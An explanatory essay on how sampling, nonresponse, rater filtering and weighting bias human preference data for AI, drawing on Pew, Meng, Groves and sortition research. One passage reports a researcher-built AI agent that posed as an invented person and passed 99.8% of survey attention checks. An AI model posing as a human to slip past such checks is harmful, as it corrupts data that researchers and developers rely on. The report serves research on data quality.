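Researchers need questions with known answers to compare the accuracy of different kinds of sample. Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, used 28 such questions in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), on subjects such as work, health and voting. It took the correct figures from government surveys and records. In June and July 2021, Pew surveyed 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of six sources. Three were opt-in samples with quotas for age by gender, ethnicity and education. The other three were panels whose members had been invited by post at randomly chosen addresses.

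Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that, after identical weighting, the opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. The opt-in error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for each group on the panels. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. Their quotas for three of the most commonly matched characteristics didn't prevent either error.

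All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who take part in politics are also more willing to take part in surveys. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. Both kinds of sample were accurate on how people had voted.

*Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Pew, 2016) compared nine opt-in samples from survey vendors and found that their accuracy varied substantially. According to the science magazine Undark (2024), YouGov, which recruited the respondents for Meta's survey, conceded that lax quality controls for younger respondents had distorted one of its polls. It said it had since tightened those controls, and it defended its overall record on elections.

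The gap between probability and opt-in panels can be much smaller outside the United States. *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels* (Vehovar and Čehovin, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compared Slovenia's largest panel of each type with official and academic surveys on about a thousand items. It measured error relative to the correct figure, so an estimate of 7% for a true 5% is off by 40%. The median error was 14% for the probability panel and 16% for the opt-in panel. The same calculation on Pew's American results gave 12% and 29%.

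The Slovenian result is a good reason not to assume that every opt-in sample is twice as inaccurate as a probability-based one. It is less reassuring about online panels in general, because members of both panels were less religious, less trusting, more left-leaning and more comfortable with technology than people in the official surveys. These differences were larger in the opt-in panel. In the American study, which didn't cover trust, Prolific's members differed from the Ipsos sample in similar ways.

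Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. They work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, takes a stricter position and advises against claiming "representativeness" for volunteer panels. The pollster Gary Langer quoted this guidance at the association's 2026 conference and criticised the habit of forgetting it (Langer, 2026).

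All these comparisons use facts that someone else has recorded. No official statistics exist on which chatbot answers people prefer, so nobody can calculate the corresponding error for a rater pool. For attitudes, Vehovar and Čehovin could only compare their panels with the European Social Survey, an academic survey that interviews people at home. The probability panel's median error was again 14%, so at least in Slovenia, attitudes were no harder to estimate than facts.

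### Respondents who claim to be someone else

Tests of a sample's make-up usually rely on what people say about themselves, and some people lie. In a February 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of the others. The true share among Americans is approximately 0%. Pew suspects that such respondents claim identities that will get them past screening questions so they can collect a reward.

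Quotas can make this worse, because a hard-to-fill quota stays open longer and gives people a reason to falsely claim membership in the group. Suppose a quota requires 20% of a sample to be Hispanic, and a quarter of the people who fill it falsely claim to be Hispanic. The reported share matches the population, but the real share is 15%, and a quarter of the answers the researcher counts as Hispanic opinion come from people who aren't Hispanic.

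More recent evidence suggests that screening helps but does not solve the problem. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Pew asked them whether they had visited the International Space Station and whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one of four such questions. The rate was 22 points higher among people claiming to be Hispanic than among white respondents. Mercer attributes this to insincere people claiming the identity, not to carelessness among Hispanic people.

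Removing everyone who failed these questions cut the share of respondents who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. An automated screening service did almost as well but would have rejected nearly half the sample. When Mercer instead kept only people whose names and addresses matched voter records, the share rose to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, and some dishonest ones had supplied details good enough to match.

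*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a study of 13,053 people, found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, even on attitudes, but often gave less valid answers. Adding two attention checks early in the questionnaire improved the answers without making the samples less representative. A rater pool carries a similar risk when nobody has verified the vendor's demographic table.

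### Which characteristics to match

To decide which characteristics to match, a researcher can estimate the error each mismatch causes. The estimate is a group's excess share of the sample multiplied by the difference in preference between that group and everyone else. In the Sentience Institute's data, 64% of Prolific respondents had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. If people who had talked with an AI were 20 points more likely to prefer answer A, that mismatch alone would move the result by 7 points. A 20-point gap between graduates and others would move it by about 2.5 points, and one between religious and non-religious people by about 3. The same gap between men and women would move it by a fraction of a point, since both samples were already balanced by gender. These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added.

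Experience with AI therefore belongs on the list for any question about how an AI should behave. How much of it a sample has depends heavily on how people were recruited. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from a German social science institute, compared 1,768 people who had joined a panel through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with 800 recruited from a probability sample. In 2023, regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common in the advertisement group. The average relative difference between the groups was 37% for answers about ChatGPT use and 15% for answers about the merits and dangers of AI. A sample can thus contain far too many AI users and still be less distorted in its opinions about AI than in its use of it, though 15% is a considerable error.

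Matching a sample on AI use requires a population figure, which no census provides. SSRS, a polling company with a probability-based panel, reported in *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) that in February 2026, 52% of Americans had used a major AI platform in the previous week. In the same month, Pew surveyed 5,119 randomly recruited adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the question's wording. Weekly use should not be more common than any use, so the two companies probably counted different products. Anyone setting a quota would have to copy the wording of the survey that supplied the target and update the target often.

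Education, religion and politics change more slowly. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten language models. They then scored 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel from 0 to 1 by how close their answers were to each model's. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims on average. People living comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to manage, and scores also rose with education. Gender is the characteristic that samples match most reliably, but women and men differed by only 0.0095, about a fifth of the gap between Protestants and Muslims.

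Those figures measure agreement with language models, not people's values, and they average over many topics, so men and women could disagree sharply on some questions and still get similar scores. But the figures suggest that a pool matched only on gender and age may miss divisions that matter more.

### How much demographics explain

Wightman and colleagues also tested how well they could predict a person's score from country and 15 other characteristics, including age, education, income, occupation and religion. Depending on the model, these together explained 28% to 43% of the variation between people, and country alone explained 7% to 28%. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of tradition or success. The best characteristics to match therefore depend on what the raters will judge.

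The scores of people who share all 16 characteristics are still about 75% to 85% as spread out as the scores of people in general. Some of that spread is noise, since anyone might answer a survey question differently on another day, and the rest is disagreement that a demographic table can't show.

Allowing for combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and rural, improved the predictions only slightly. If the same is true of ratings, simple quotas that match each characteristic separately may be nearly as good as matching every combination, and a GRI of 0.34 on country by gender by age would make the practical problem look worse than it is. The example of the pool without young rural people depended on age having opposite effects in towns and the countryside, and such reversals seem to have been rare in these data.

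Differences in views that demographics don't explain bias a panel when they also affect who joins, as with the volunteers from the AI forum. A French panel could match the country on age, religion, occupation and region and still overstate how much the French like chatbots.

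## What do low response, drop-out and filtering do?

Most of the people researchers invite never make it into the final dataset. Many don't reply, some give up halfway, and researchers discard answers that look careless. These losses bias the average only if a person's views affect the chance that their answers are included. When the bias comes from people not answering, survey researchers call it nonresponse bias.

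### How the bias arises

Suppose the public is evenly split on whether chatbots should give medical advice. Researchers invite a random sample to take a survey, and 6% of supporters answer but only 3% of opponents do, perhaps because people who like chatbots find the survey more interesting. The overall response rate is 4.5%. For every 100 supporters and 100 opponents invited, six supporters and three opponents answer, so measured support is 6/9, or 67%, instead of the true 50%.

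To get a general formula, let p be a person's chance of answering and y the person's view, with 1 for support and 0 for opposition. People with a high p turn up among the respondents more often, so in a large survey the respondents' average view is close to

average(p × y) / average(p)

The covariance of p and y measures how far the two rise and fall together. It equals average(p × y) − average(p) × average(y). If we use this to replace average(p × y), and then subtract the true average of y, we get

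nonresponse bias = covariance(p, y) / average(p)

In the example, average(p × y) is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.045 × 0.5 = 0.0075. Dividing by 0.045 gives 0.167, or about 17 percentage points.

Suppose the researchers offer more money, so that 60% of supporters and 30% of opponents answer. The response rate rises to 45%, but the error does not change, because the covariance and the average chance of answering both become ten times larger.

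| Supporters who answer | Opponents who answer | Response rate | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 4.5% | 67% |
| 12% | 4% | 8% | 75% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 56% |

Reminders that work better on supporters than on opponents can raise both the response rate and the error, as in the second row. Only a very high response rate limits the error. If people are evenly split on a proposal and more than 75% respond, supporters can't be twice as likely to respond as opponents, because more than 100% of supporters would have to respond.

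If the two camps have the same mix of ages, incomes and regions, the respondents will have that mix too. A test that compares respondents with the population on those characteristics would find only chance differences in every row of the table. Weighting by the same characteristics wouldn't help, because no group would be too large or too small.

### What response rates predict

*Issues Facing the Field* (2008), a note by a large group of survey researchers, calls nonresponse rates poor indicators of error, but adds that the profession and the public had learned to judge surveys by them. Much of the evidence came from the survey methodologist Robert Groves, who reported in 2006 that response rates had little systematic relationship to bias. In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) then compiled 59 studies designed to measure this bias. Such studies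 need information about the people who didn't answer, which some researchers already had in their lists and others got by matching the people they had invited to official records. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the 59 studies showed very little correlation between response rates and bias.

The formula makes this less surprising, because the covariance can differ between questions in a survey even though the response rate is the same. Pew Research Center found that American telephone polls with low response overstated adults' participation in sports or recreation organisations in the previous year by about 16 percentage points, but low response caused no comparable bias in party or religious affiliation. People who join clubs are probably also more willing to answer polls. Similarly, people interested in AI may be more willing to answer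 surveys about it.

Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, warns against concluding that response rates don't matter at all. Wagner quotes a later analysis, which found that bias also depends on characteristics of the whole study, including its response rate, and called response rates "far from irrelevant". This fits the last row of the table. A high rate leaves less room for error, though a low one doesn't prove there is any.

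Pressing reluctant people to respond doesn't reliably reduce bias. The National Academies found no proof that raising response rates automatically reduces it, and they cite evidence that extraordinary efforts to do so can increase bias for some estimates. Reluctant people may also answer less carefully. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008) wrote in a draft review, *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, that this question had worried practitioners for at least four decades without an answer. A developer therefore learns little about whether workers' preferences are typical when a data vendor reports how many of them accept rating jobs.

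### Why a large sample doesn't help

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the error in a form that shows what sample size can and can't do. For a population of N people, of whom n are in the data,

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's views (0.5 for an evenly split public), and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's view and whether they are in the data. The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any dataset, however people got into it.

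Drawing people at random makes ρ extremely small, typically about 1/√N. This cancels out the size of the population and leaves the familiar margin of error, which depends only on the number of answers. When people select themselves, nothing forces ρ to shrink as the population grows. A self-selected dataset is then about as accurate as a random sample of

n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

people. Meng estimated from polls before the 2016 American election that ρ was about 0.005 in size for support for Donald Trump, which looks negligible. But with 2.3 million answers from 230 million eligible voters, the formula gives a random sample of about 400 people.

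The result is far worse for the chat product in the earlier example, which had 1.45 million votes from 100 million users. There ρ is about 0.04, and the votes are only as informative as a random sample of eight or nine users.

Testing the identity requires a question with a known answer. In 2021 Valerie Bradley and colleagues used the US vaccination rate, which was known because health authorities were counting the doses. A survey that recruited through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week, yet in May 2021 it overstated the share of adults who had had a first dose by 17 points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. The bureau had drawn its sample at random, but fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week, came much closer.

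At one point the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people, although its calculated margin of error was tiny. The researchers could work this out only because they had official counts to compare it with. No equivalent counts exist for a rater pool, so nobody can calculate its ρ.

### Who agrees to give an opinion

Panels recruited by random selection lose people in several stages, and the losses compound. If 12% of the people invited join a panel, 40% of those are still members a few years later and 85% of the remaining members answer a particular survey, the cumulative response rate is 0.12 × 0.40 × 0.85, or about 4%. Reporting only the 85% would hide most of the loss. OpinionQA, a widely used comparison of models' opinions with Americans', takes its human answers from Pew's American Trends Panel, which has a cumulative response rate of only a few per cent.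 Even so, panels of this kind were more accurate than opt-in samples in Pew's comparison with official figures, though they overstated voter turnout.

Taking part in a citizens' assembly requires much more than answering a questionnaire. Organisers invite randomly chosen people to spend several days or weekends hearing evidence and agreeing on recommendations. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, examined a dataset of assemblies and similar bodies kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the 343 cases with a usable figure, the median share of invited people who agreed to take part was 4%, and the share was below 11% in nine cases out of ten. About half of the dataset's acceptance rates are missing.

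The figures are also hard to compare, because organisers count acceptance differently. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 expressed interest in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool of potential members, so the acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

Organisers usually choose the final members to match the population on characteristics such as age and gender. This can't supply the views of people who declined the invitation. One of the few studies of why people decline, summarised by Spada and Peixoto, found that some dislike public meetings or doubt their political competence, while others feel alienated from politics or expect the assembly to change nothing. Even mandatory service doesn't fully solve the problem, as American juries still have too many white, older and educated members.

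In *How representative is it really?*, a published exchange, the assembly designer Kyle Redman defends small assemblies partly on the ground that they can require 80% support for a proposal, which leaves a wide margin for error. Spada and Peixoto reply that members change their minds during discussion, and that who is in the room affects how their views change. The bias formula suggests a further objection. If the public is evenly split on a proposal, and 6.4% of supporters but only 1.6% of opponents accept the invitation, the overall acceptance rate is 4% and supporters make up 80% of the assembly before discussion begins. A fourfold difference in acceptance rates would be extreme, but a low overall rate does not rule it out.

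The closest evidence about AI comes from people's stated intentions. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 German members of Prolific whether they would join a survey panel in which language models answer some of the questions. About 69% said they probably would, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. People willing to join the panel with language models scored 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who were unwilling, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They were also more often male and further to the right politically, but no more or less educated.

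The bias also equals the share of people who don't take part multiplied by the gap between participants and non-participants. Here that is 0.31 × 0.50, so a panel of willing people would score about 0.16 too high. If only 5% were willing and the gap were the same, the error would be about 0.48. A gender quota could remove the part of the error that comes from gender, but not the part that comes from attitudes within each gender.

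These were answers to a hypothetical question from people who had already joined Prolific, so they don't show what Germans who would never join would do. Losses at different stages can also offset each other. Romberg and colleagues expect Prolific's members to be further left than the country as a whole, so losing left-leaning people would make the panel more politically representative. Losses at the two stages probably skew attitudes to AI in the same direction, if people who do paid tasks online are already more comfortable with technology than most.

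### Samples without a response rate

Romberg and colleagues sent their invitation to 6,032 eligible members of Prolific, and 1,201 completed the survey. This 20% is not a response rate, because the researchers opened about 300 places at each of four times and closed the survey once these were full. Some of the other 4,800 may never have seen the invitation, and others may have been willing but too late. More importantly, the 6,032 were already volunteers, and nobody knows how many Germans could have joined Prolific but didn't.

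A response rate can be calculated only when researchers have selected a defined set of people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) has a response rate for only one of its two samples. The team emailed 9,407 people chosen at random from a list of those who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and 582 (6.2%) answered at least one question. The other sample, drawn from the American public through Prolific and matched on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, has no response rate. The public sample could be the better of the two, but the missing rate isn't evidence that it is. Readers may conclude otherwise when they see 6.2% next to a sample described as nationally representative.

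A known response rate lets us calculate how far non-response could have skewed a result. In the AI researchers' sample, 68% agreed that developers should begin putting safeguards in place now. If we assume nothing about the 93.8% who didn't answer, the figure for everyone who received the email could be anywhere from 4% to 98%. Few people would take those extremes seriously, but a narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Dreksler and colleagues made it more plausible that these people resemble the respondents by mentioning only AI in the email, so that people with strong views on machine consciousness had less reason than usual to reply.

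### Ways of detecting nonresponse bias

Since the response rate is a poor guide, statisticians have developed measures of how evenly people respond. The best known are R-indicators. To calculate one, researchers take characteristics that they know for everybody they invited, such as age and district, and use them to estimate each person's chance of answering. They then measure how much those chances vary:

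R = 1 − 2 × S(p)

S(p) is the standard deviation of the chances. If everyone is equally likely to answer, R is 1.

An R-indicator can mislead unless one reads it together with the response rate. In the survey on medical advice, half the public answers with a chance of 0.06 and half with 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.015 and R is 0.97, which looks excellent. With chances of 0.60 and 0.30, R falls to 0.70, although the error is identical. Dividing S(p) by the average chance of answering solves this, because a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The largest possible bias is therefore

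S(p) / average(p) × σ

In both versions of the survey this gives 0.33 × 0.5, or 17 points, which is the actual error.

This limit is correct only if the researchers know each person's chance of responding. In practice they estimate the chances from age and district. If supporters and opponents have the same ages and live in the same places, the estimated chances will all be equal, so R will be 1.00 and the calculated limit will be zero. For opt-in samples, the chances of responding are undefined, as Hadfield and Konya point out. A company that sends feedback requests to randomly chosen users could calculate an R-indicator from its logs, but the logs would have to contain something related to the preferences in question.

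Going back to the people who didn't answer gives more direct evidence. Researchers draw a random sample of them and try much harder, for instance by visiting them or paying them more. In the survey on medical advice, the 95.5% who didn't answer are 49% in favour. If everyone in the follow-up replies, the researchers can combine the two figures:

0.045 × 67% + 0.955 × 49% ≈ 50%

They have recovered the correct answer, and the gap between 67% and 49% has shown them the bias.

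A follow-up with its own nonresponse can seem to confirm a wrong result. If 80% of the supporters in it respond and 40% of the opponents do, the response rate is a respectable 60% and measured support is 66%. The researchers would think they had confirmed their original 67%. A follow-up is most informative when nearly everyone answers, or when it uses a different approach that appeals to different people. A developer could try this cheaply by paying a random set of users who ignore the thumbs buttons to rate some answers.

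### Drop-out and attention checks

The results may leave out people who stop partway through a questionnaire or fail an attention check, a question that tells them which answer to choose so that researchers can spot those who aren't reading. As before, removing people shifts the average answer by the share removed multiplied by the difference in average between those who stay and those who go.

In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, losses from drop-out and filtering were minor compared with the 94% of AI researchers who never responded. Of the 838 members of the public who began, 12 failed the attention check. Even if all 12 had held the same view, removing them could hardly have moved any percentage by more than 1.4 points. About 9% of the public sample and 14% of the AI researchers didn't finish. The survey showed its main blocks of questions in random order, so no topic always came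 last and lost the most people.

Filters can remove much more when a panel contains many dishonest respondents. In the survey that Mercer analysed, 18% failed the trick questions. Rater pools can lose even larger shares, because a developer may discard everyone below a chosen standard of quality.

### Do filters remove noise or people?

The rating study by Ghafouri and colleagues shows how much can depend on such a standard. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, the researchers calculated the ratio between the spread of scores within a theme and the spread in random groupings of that rater's own scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes, which the researchers treat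 as a sign of weak or unstable preferences.

They then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated the prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. Dropping one half would move the pool's average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The paper also doesn't explain how it calculated that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the inconsistent half did so on 11. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine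 both comparisons. An effect on 11% of prompts would still be considerable for a step that many developers regard as routine cleaning.

It is harder to say whether this filter removes noise. Some of the inconsistency is plainly noise. In PRISM, one participant saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100, though it was only a user writing "Hello" and the model offering to help. The researchers looked at 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

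It is unclear how common this is. The paper's main text classes 20% of PRISM's similar pairs as inconsistent, while an appendix gives 55% for about 44,000 pairs. Pairing different models' answers to each opening message would produce roughly that many pairs. Raters are supposed to score different answers differently, so the 55% may include differences that are not inconsistencies.

Inconsistent raters may look more permissive only because they answer at random, though Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their permissiveness rules out ordinary noise. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average 50. If attentive people rate a set of prompts 70 on average, careless raters will seem 20 points more tolerant of harm even if their views are no more tolerant. In that case, removing them would make the result more accurate.

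Some of the discarded raters may instead have been paying closer attention than the rest. A theme such as hacking includes both idle curiosity and requests for help with an attack. A rater who scores five such prompts 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them, while one who gives all five 90 may be reacting to the word "hacking". The second rater would do better on the ratio. If careful raters were discarded this way, the filter selects people who judge by topic, and the model learns a stricter and cruder idea of harm.

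Comparing raters' demographics before and after filtering wouldn't show whether the filtering changed the results. The researchers found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could remove half of the raters and change the verdict on many prompts while leaving the demographic table almost unchanged.

Asking the same person the same question again is a better test, because a careless rater will give a different score, while a permissive one will give another low score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a project costing $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. Repetition can't detect a person who consistently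 misunderstands the instructions. The researchers leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

Filtering by agreement with other raters is riskier. Suppose that, on a divisive subject, 60 of 100 careful raters always prefer one kind of answer and 40 always prefer the other. If the developer drops the 25 people who disagree most often with the majority, all 25 come from the minority. Support for the majority's choice rises from 60% to 80%, the reward gap rises from +0.41 to +1.39, and the pool looks more reliable because its members agree more.

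Such a filter also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. For example, people who spend their shifts reading distressing material might come to favour more soothing replies. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data showing that it happens. If it does, the affected raters would agree with one another and pass the check.

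### Answers that AI wrote

Survey researchers now also have to identify answers that came from AI instead of a person. In their June 2026 survey, Romberg and colleagues asked Prolific members in Germany whether they used AI in their work on the site. About 73% said they didn't, 6% said it wrote answers or chose options for them, and the rest said they used it only to polish their language. The researchers promised that admitting AI use would have no consequences, and a spot check of written answers also suggested little use. They cite a Prolific study that found few AI agents on such platforms, though Prolific has an interest in that result.

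A 2025 study by the sociologist Simone Zhang and two colleagues found a higher figure. About 34% of the Prolific participants they asked said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. The two results are closer than they seem, because 27% of the Germans used AI in some way, including for polishing. Both results depend on people answering honestly, and those who hand their work to a chatbot have the most reason to hide it.

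For a rater pool, the 6% who let AI write or choose their answers matter more than those who use it to correct their spelling. A rater who compares two responses only has to click, so there is no prose to inspect. People who consult the same chatbot also tend to make the same choices, so their answers don't cancel out. In the earlier example, 45% of the country preferred answer A. If one judgement in ten came, without the developer's knowledge, from a chatbot that always chose A, the recorded figure would be 50.5%, enough to reverse the sign of the reward gap.

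Attention checks offer little protection against AI-written answers. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. In the public sample of Dreksler and colleagues, about 98.6% of people passed their attention checks. The comparison is rough because the checks were different, but a developer who adds more checks of this kind to block AI-written answers may remove more people than AI agents.

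## Can weighting or a lottery repair an unbalanced pool?

A developer with an unbalanced pool can keep all the ratings and count some more than others, or train only on ratings from a balanced subset of the raters. Either way, the developer is limited to the people who joined.

### Weighting the 80–20 pool

Survey researchers usually repair an unbalanced sample by post-stratification. They divide people into groups and give every member of a group the same weight, which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For the 80–20 pool and a country with two equal groups, the weights are

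group 1: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

group 2: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

In a pool of 1,000, the 800 raters from group 1 now count as 500 people, and so do the 200 from group 2. The weighted preference for answer A is

0.8 × 0.625 × 70% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 45%

which is the country's figure. In training, the developer multiplies each preference pair's contribution by the weight of the rater who supplied it, and the reward gap moves from +0.41 to −0.20. If some people rate far more than others, the developer has to calculate the weights from each group's share of the ratings, not its share of the raters.

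The repair costs precision, because half of the result now rests on 200 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting next to their index. If p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population,

design effect = Σ q² / p = 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 = 1.56

Dividing 1,000 by 1.56 gives 640, so the weighted pool is about as precise as 640 raters from a pool that was balanced from the start. (The formula assumes that opinions vary equally within each group. Group 2 is slightly more united in this example, and the exact figure is nearer 700.)

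Having too few people from a group is a much bigger problem than having too many. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a country, and of two pools of 1,000 raters, one has 2% from the minority and the other has 38%. Both are off by 18 points and score 0.82 on Hadfield and Konya's index, but after weighting, the first is as precise as 377 raters and the second as 879. Each of the 20 minority raters in the first pool also counts as ten people, so a single careless one can distort the results a lot.

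### What weights can't restore

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members in the pool. The earlier pool that matched its country separately on age and on urban or rural residence had no rural people under 45, who were 20% of the population. Its raters preferred A 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the whole country. If the developer weights the other three groups and leaves out the missing one, the result is 51%. If the developer gives the missing group's weight to older rural raters, the result is 49%, which is closer to the country's 55% than the unweighted result but still trains the model to rank A below B.

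Weighting also relies on the raters from each group being typical of that group. Suppose that half of each group in the country prefers A. The raters from group 1 match their group, but only 20% of the few raters from group 2 prefer A. The unweighted 80–20 pool gives 44%, which is 6 points too low. Weighting the two groups equally gives 35%, which is 15 points too low, because it gives the unusual raters more influence. When Pauketat and colleagues compared two American samples, the characteristics they knew about explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, which suggests that this problem could arise in practice.

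False claims about identity do similar harm. Someone who pretends to belong to group 2 gets the weight of 2.5 along with the payment.

### Copying labels with PAIR

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply post-stratification by duplicating ratings in the dataset. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, multiplies the usual weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. A rating with a rounded weight of 4 then appears four times in the training data. For the 80–20 pool, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 into exactly 1 and 4, so the developer would add three copies of every rating from group 2 and change nothing else.

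Most pools don't give whole-number weights so easily. In a 70–30 pool, a constant of 1.4 gives weights of 1 and 2.33. Rounding the second down to 2 leaves group 1 with 54% of the data instead of half. A constant of 4.2 gives weights of exactly 3 and 7, but makes the dataset more than four times as large.

To test the method, the researchers took 3,000 tweets, each labelled by 15 people as offensive or not and as hate speech or not. They used 12 of the labels on each tweet to estimate how likely an average annotator was to call it offensive. Then they invented a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and type B more likely, by a margin that the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points.

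They generated four sets of labels:

| Dataset | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that can classify text, on each set and tested it on 500 tweets it hadn't seen. They measured calibration, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who found it offensive. They also measured F1, a common accuracy score for yes-or-no predictions.

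For offensive language, the two unbalanced datasets produced worse calibration, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. The adjusted dataset did about as well as the representative one at every margin. F1 scores hardly differed among the four datasets, because a model that predicts 70% instead of 90% still labels the text offensive. A developer who checks only whether a reward model picks the winner in each pair could miss the same kind of distortion, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gap as well as its sign.

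The results for hate speech were weaker. Annotators had applied that label only about 17% of the time, and PAIR did not improve the models' calibration or accuracy on the full set of tweets. The researchers did see signs of improvement on tweets where annotators were closely divided.

The experiment tested weighting under nearly ideal conditions. Everyone of a given type had the same leaning, and the type B annotators in the pool were just like those outside it. Copying labels works when those assumptions hold, but Eckman and colleagues say that in real projects it is hard to know which characteristics affect people's labels. They advise looking for characteristics that influence both the labels and people's willingness to do the work. Copying labels also adds no information, so the 12 labels per tweet in the adjusted dataset are about as precise as eight independent ones, based on the design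 effect.

### Filling an assembly by lottery

A different repair is sortition, the selection of people for a public task by lottery, which organisers of citizens' assemblies use to get a balanced group from an unbalanced set of volunteers. *Why Sortition Algorithms?*, an online guide from the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits members for these assemblies, gives an example. The organisers write to 10,000 randomly chosen households in a city of about 200,000 households, and about 400 people respond for around 50 seats. The organisers set quotas from census figures and then hold a lottery that can only produce panels meeting those quotas.

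A simple draw from the volunteers would reproduce their imbalance. In *Mini-Public Selection*, Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) imagine an assembly on climate change in a place where 18% of people are "not very concerned" about it, but only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers (5%) are. A simple draw for 100 seats would pick about five of them, far below a quota of 16 to 20. To seat 18, the organisers must give those 50 volunteers an average chance of 36%, while the other 950 average less than 9%. Quotas therefore rule out equal chances whenever groups volunteer at different rates.

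Quotas still leave a lot of choice about how unequal volunteers' chances of selection are. Older programs picked people one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Nobody controlled the resulting chances, which were close to zero for some volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that first makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.

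For example, suppose seven people volunteer for a two-seat assembly, and the quotas require one man and one woman, one of them younger and the other older. The volunteers are three younger women, two older men, one older woman and one younger man. Six of the seven valid pairs combine a younger woman with an older man, and the seventh combines the older woman with the younger man.

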